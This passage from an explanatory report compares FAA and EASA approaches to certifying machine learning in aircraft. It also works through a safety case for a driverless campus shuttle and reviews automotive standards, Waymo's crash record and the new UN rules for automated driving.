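The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as in development, and in late October the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, listed it as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. There is no sign that it has been published. Supporting information, use cases and a report on reinforcement learning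 are due in June 2027.

### The FAA's objection

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the two authorities from the manufacturers' side. They report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on development processes rather than on evaluating the model that will actually fly. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model:

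- Precision: how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- Behavior: what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it.
- Expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the model's output is.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
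- Data completeness: whether the data cover all valid input values.

For each system, the applicant would turn these into requirements and provide evidence that the deployed model meets them.

The objection is reasonable, because without traceability from requirements to weights, a team could document every step faithfully and still produce a network that fails in dim morning light. But a test result is reliable only if the test is sound, and examining the finished model will not reveal that test images leaked into the training set or that the same labeling error affects both sets. EASA therefore holds that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

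In practice the two positions overlap. Many of EASA's objectives concern tests of the finished model, and the FAA's sixth characteristic concerns the data. The agencies disagree mainly over how much a well-documented process should count when evidence about the model is limited. Bezzecchi and his co-authors warn that unless the agencies agree, manufacturers may have to do the certification work twice, and the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

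The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI favors learning from individual projects, starting with low-risk ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an example, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial, since it is level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

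Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its training process to the FAA, and submitted the results of tests against the requirements. It included the training process despite the FAA's objection to process-based standards. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, a document for settling new questions in a particular project.

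The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing approval system, but this was a favorable case. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, which makes the network easier to train and check. A network that interprets runway camera images has no such reference, and a pilot on final approach has less time to question a wrong answer. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly a company's account of its own project.

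### What proofs and guards earn

Issue 02 gives limited credit to formal methods, which include neural network verification. EASA calls them promising for showing robustness, but notes that for now they work only locally, around particular inputs. It suggests using them to find inputs that cause the network to make errors, which developers can then add to the training data. EASA also expects that developers will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to confirm that the model keeps its important properties when it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. A proof can therefore support several objectives, but the developer must still do the work on data and training.

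EASA more clearly expects run-time monitoring. The system should detect inputs outside the operational design domain and keep the aircraft safe when they occur. EASA acknowledges that this is relatively simple for a few numerical inputs and much harder for images. Because EASA expects monitoring anyway, adding a monitor does not obviously reduce the other requirements a developer has to meet.

In conventional practice, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level if an independent one protects against its failures. Issue 02 forbids such reductions for items inside a machine learning constituent until there is more experience with the technology, so a guard packaged with the network cannot lower the network's required level.

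The text is less clear about whether a guard outside the constituent can lower the level the network needs. If a landing function is level B and the network must be too, EASA will not accept the network. If an independent level B guard allows engineers to assign it level C, the network could qualify. The ban covers only items within the constituent, and engineers still assign the constituent's own level through the usual safety assessment, which considers the system's architecture. That seems to permit the lower level, but nothing in Issue 02 confirms this. The FAA made no allowance for the Collins network being only one component of a larger piece of software, but this is weak evidence about guards because the function was already at level D.

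Proposed Issue 03 may offer another route. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes a one-level reduction for systems that demonstrably make operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. It would depend on the whole system's benefit, whether or not the system contained a guard.

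### Links to DARPA's program

The clearest documented link between Assured Autonomy and this work is Darren Cofer, who presented Collins's run-time assurance research for the program and later co-wrote the comparison of the FAA and EASA. Collins was also involved in both, but the comparison contains no evidence that the cruise-level adviser came from DARPA's research. Boeing is another shared participant, and one of Issue 02's use cases is an automatic taxiing system from a joint project with the company. TaxiNet performs the same task, but the shared company and task do not show that EASA drew on the program.

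EASA's plans for systems in service also resemble DARPA's continual assurance. Developers must record operational data, watch for changes in performance and keep the safety assessment up to date. But EASA has engineers review these data over the product's life, whereas DARPA wanted software to re-evaluate the assurance case while the vehicle was moving.

Bezzecchi and colleagues name three outside sources for the draft standard: a French white paper on machine learning in certified systems, the University of York's AMLAS guidance, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. They cite no DARPA work. Developers who follow AMLAS or UL 4600 make an explicit argument that their system is safe.

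## Arguing that a whole vehicle is safe

People who favor safety cases argue that no single proof, test or process is enough to show that a whole vehicle is safe. A proof about a neural network does not cover the brakes, for example, and a well-documented training process does not show that a car will notice a pedestrian in the rain. In their view, the developer has to argue from all the evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, in a form that others can check and challenge.

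### A small assurance case

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers around a campus at up to 10 m/s, or 22 mph. A neural network looks for pedestrians in the camera images. A laser scanner, which cannot tell a person from a trash can, triggers the brakes if anything is in the way. The developer's case has three claims:

- Top claim: the shuttle fails to react to no more than 2 in a million pedestrians in its path.
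- Subclaim 1: the network misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The evidence is its results on campus images that played no part in training.
- Subclaim 2: when the network misses someone, the scanner misses that person no more than 1 time in 1,000. The evidence is a series of track tests with dummies.

Together, the subclaims allow one miss in a million, which is within the limit. By the zero-failure rule, each subclaim needs only 3,000 encounters without a miss, while testing the top claim directly would take 1.5 million. This saving in testing depends on the scanner's failures being unrelated to the network's.

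A reviewer might therefore ask about heavy rain, which can impair both sensors at once. Suppose 1 percent of encounters happen in heavy rain, and each sensor then misses one pedestrian in 20. Both will miss the same person in

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025,

or 25 in a million encounters. Each sensor can still have an overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. But of every 1,000 pedestrians the network misses, the scanner now misses about 25. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. It defeats the second subclaim, and the top claim fails with it.

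The developer could add radar, improve the sensors or keep the shuttle out of heavy rain. The last option is cheap, but the safety claim then holds only if something detects the rain.

### Updating the case in operation

The shuttle's evidence is now conditional, in DARPA's terms, and a dynamic assurance case would track the condition. When a sensor detects heavy rain, the software marks the second subclaim as unsupported. The top claim no longer holds at full speed, so the shuttle slows down. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 2.5 m/s² on wet pavement, it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s but only 3.3 m from 3 m/s. The developer must already have evidence that the sensors work at that shorter range in rain.

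Updating matters because an average can hide dangerous conditions. With the numbers above, both sensors miss about 1 pedestrian in 4 million in ordinary weather but 1 in 400 in heavy rain.

Vanderbilt University's ReSonAte, developed under Assured Autonomy, estimates risk in a similar way while a vehicle operates. Engineers start from a bow-tie diagram, which shows the threats that could lead to a dangerous event, the possible consequences, and the barriers meant to stop them. ReSonAte then updates its estimate of each barrier's chance of failing based on current conditions, such as the weather, detected faults and warnings about unfamiliar inputs. The team tested it on a simulated car and a simulated underwater vehicle. Simulation lets researchers stage many collisions and compare them with the estimates, but a barrier may fail more often on a real road.

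Such software can respond only to conditions that someone thought to include. If nobody had included rain, the software would still have treated the shuttle's safety case as valid during a downpour.

### Hazards without a fault

The shuttle can fail to detect a pedestrian in the rain even when nothing on it is broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so the car industry wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is inadequate for the situation. The absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards is called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers.

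*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two standards can lead to different results. The team, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyzed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If the perception software misclassifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The team gave this hazard no integrity level under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible for the car. ISO 21448 required further assessment, because the hazard could cause severe injuries that a driver might not be able to prevent.

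ISO 21448 sorts situations into four areas, shown here with examples from the shuttle:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight | An adult crosses in heavy rain |
| Unknown | An untested situation that the shuttle would handle | A situation nobody has thought of that the shuttle would not handle |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They analyze the design to find conditions that could trigger a failure, test the vehicle under those conditions, then improve it or restrict where it operates. To find unknown hazards, they drive on real roads and run varied simulations. Each discovery moves a situation from unknown to known, and a successful fix makes it no longer hazardous.

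Developers can't count the hazardous situations that remain unknown, but they can estimate how often new ones turn up. If 10,000 hours of representative driving reveal none, the zero-failure rule gives 95 percent confidence that they occur at a rate below three per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, covers 10,000 hours daily, so it could still meet up to three new hazardous situations a day.

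The standard leaves developers to set and justify the level of risk they accept. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for doing so, including that an automated function should be at least as safe as the system it replaces. Developers then turn this overall risk limit into measurable targets for particular types of situations.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to components that use AI. It requires developers to trace data requirements back to safety requirements, analyze how gaps in the data could cause harm, and report any conditions in which the component falls short. Its treatment of data overlaps with EASA's learning assurance, but developers put the results into an explicit safety argument.

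In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a network that detects stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use that number, the car's braking distance and the camera's frame rate to derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95 percent of frames taken within 80 m of one. Further requirements limit false detections and errors in the sign's position.

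The engineers then combine these into one measure, mean average precision, and require the network to score at least 0.90 in different levels of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and with signs partly hidden or damaged.

The developers start with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads and remove signs that Britain does not use. Too few images show heavy rain, so they create more with generative AI and check a random sample. Other people assemble the final test set, adding difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

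The example also shows how much room for doubt an argument can leave. The listed conditions form 1,728 combinations, some of which may be impossible. Covering every combination with one image of each type of sign would take more than 74,000 images, which is more than the original collection holds. The 95 percent requirement also allows both harmless and harmful errors. A network could meet it while missing a few frames of every sign, which would be harmless, or while missing one sign in 20 throughout the approach.

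For fog, Hawkins uses DeepCert, which combines testing with neural network verification. The chosen network stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on DeepCert's scale. The developers would still have to establish what density of real fog that level represents, and tell the vehicle's designers if the car might encounter thicker fog.

DeepCert provides a small link to Assured Autonomy through its co-author Clark Barrett of Stanford University, which worked with Collins in the program. Hawkins does not attribute any part of the approach to DARPA.

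### UL 4600 and the whole vehicle

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for vehicles that drive without constant supervision. It recommends adding ISO 5083, which covers the design and validation of automated driving systems, and UL 4600, which covers the safety case.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, specifies the topics a safety case must address. According to UL, the standards organization that publishes it, these include risk analysis, testing, the reliability of software tools, the integrity of data, and interaction with people other than drivers. The standard also includes a process for someone other than the developer to assess the case.

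*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how, after a vehicle is released, developers use safety performance indicators attached to the claims in the safety case to detect when a claim might be false. Some indicators, such as collisions, measure harm directly. Others, such as the rate at which a sensor malfunctions, give earlier warning. Wagner and Carlan's company, Edge Case Research, helped develop the UL standard.

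On the shuttle, a useful early indicator would be how often the scanner brakes for a pedestrian the network missed. The case allows about 10 of these in 10,000 encounters. If the shuttle records 30, the first subclaim is almost certainly false, and the developer can learn this before anyone is hurt. Wagner and Carlan say the response to a violated claim may include grounding the fleet.

They also propose "live" safety cases, in which software automatically checks claims against new evidence. This resembles DARPA's dynamic assurance, but it covers a whole fleet instead of a single vehicle on a trip. Wagner and Carlan do not list Assured Autonomy among the standards and handbooks behind their framework.

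UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not define an acceptable level of risk. UL intends it for cars, mining and farm machines, and lightweight drones, and expects later standards to adapt it to particular products. A single failure rate would hardly suit all these machines, and how much risk the public should bear is not purely an engineering question. The drawback is that two companies can both comply while accepting very different risks.

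### Do safety cases find faults?

Critics object that developers write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should be looking for ways it could cause harm.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. Contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the fleet before one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his 2009 official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

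Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Defenders can therefore argue that the method was sound but badly applied. The reviewer's question about rain shows how a well-run case can expose a fault, and UL 4600 adds independent assessment and indicators that can show the developer's claims to be false. But assessors depend heavily on information from the developer, and there is little evidence on how often writing a safety case finds faults that ordinary engineering would have missed.

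### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Crash records are a more direct test of whether a vehicle is safe, though not of the safety case behind it. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would have produced about three deaths. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo is slightly short of that distance, and its record includes at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit a turning Waymo from behind and ended up in front of another car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even if this were the only death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a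 one in five chance of having one death or none over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its figures also end before August 2026. That month, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

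The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo counted 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, provides independent support. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds 68 percent fewer per mile than for human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

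Waymo's total crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported, and they relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

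Individual crashes can reveal weak assumptions that an average hides. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In October 2025, however, a routing error sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo had left its operational design domain, and stopping, the usual safe fallback, created a new hazard.

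The results support Waymo's claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where the cars operate, but crash counts cannot show how much of the difference is due to its safety case.

### What the law requires

ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 5083 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer makes them mandatory. New United Nations rules make a safety case a condition of approval.

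A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the rules on June 24, 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) confirms that the final version is built around a safety case and a safety management system (the company's procedures for managing risk). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), auditors must examine these procedures, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report their performance. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

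The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. The UN rules therefore share this weakness with UL 4600, although in their case a public authority can question the safety argument and demand more tests.

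The forum adopted the same text under two treaties, with different legal effects. Under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide how to bring the rules into its own law. UN News reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. But in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted them, gave January 2027 as the expected date.

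In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A requirement to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk fits poorly into that system. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that the country had no federal regulation for automated driving systems and would almost certainly not copy the UN text. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand the federal regulator's authority and replace the current mix of state rules. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the UN draft, as its delegate explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

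The UN's requirement to monitor vehicles after release resembles DARPA's continual assurance, but the UN work has separate origins. In the same session, Canada's delegate traced it back a decade to UN working groups, which would mean it began before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017.
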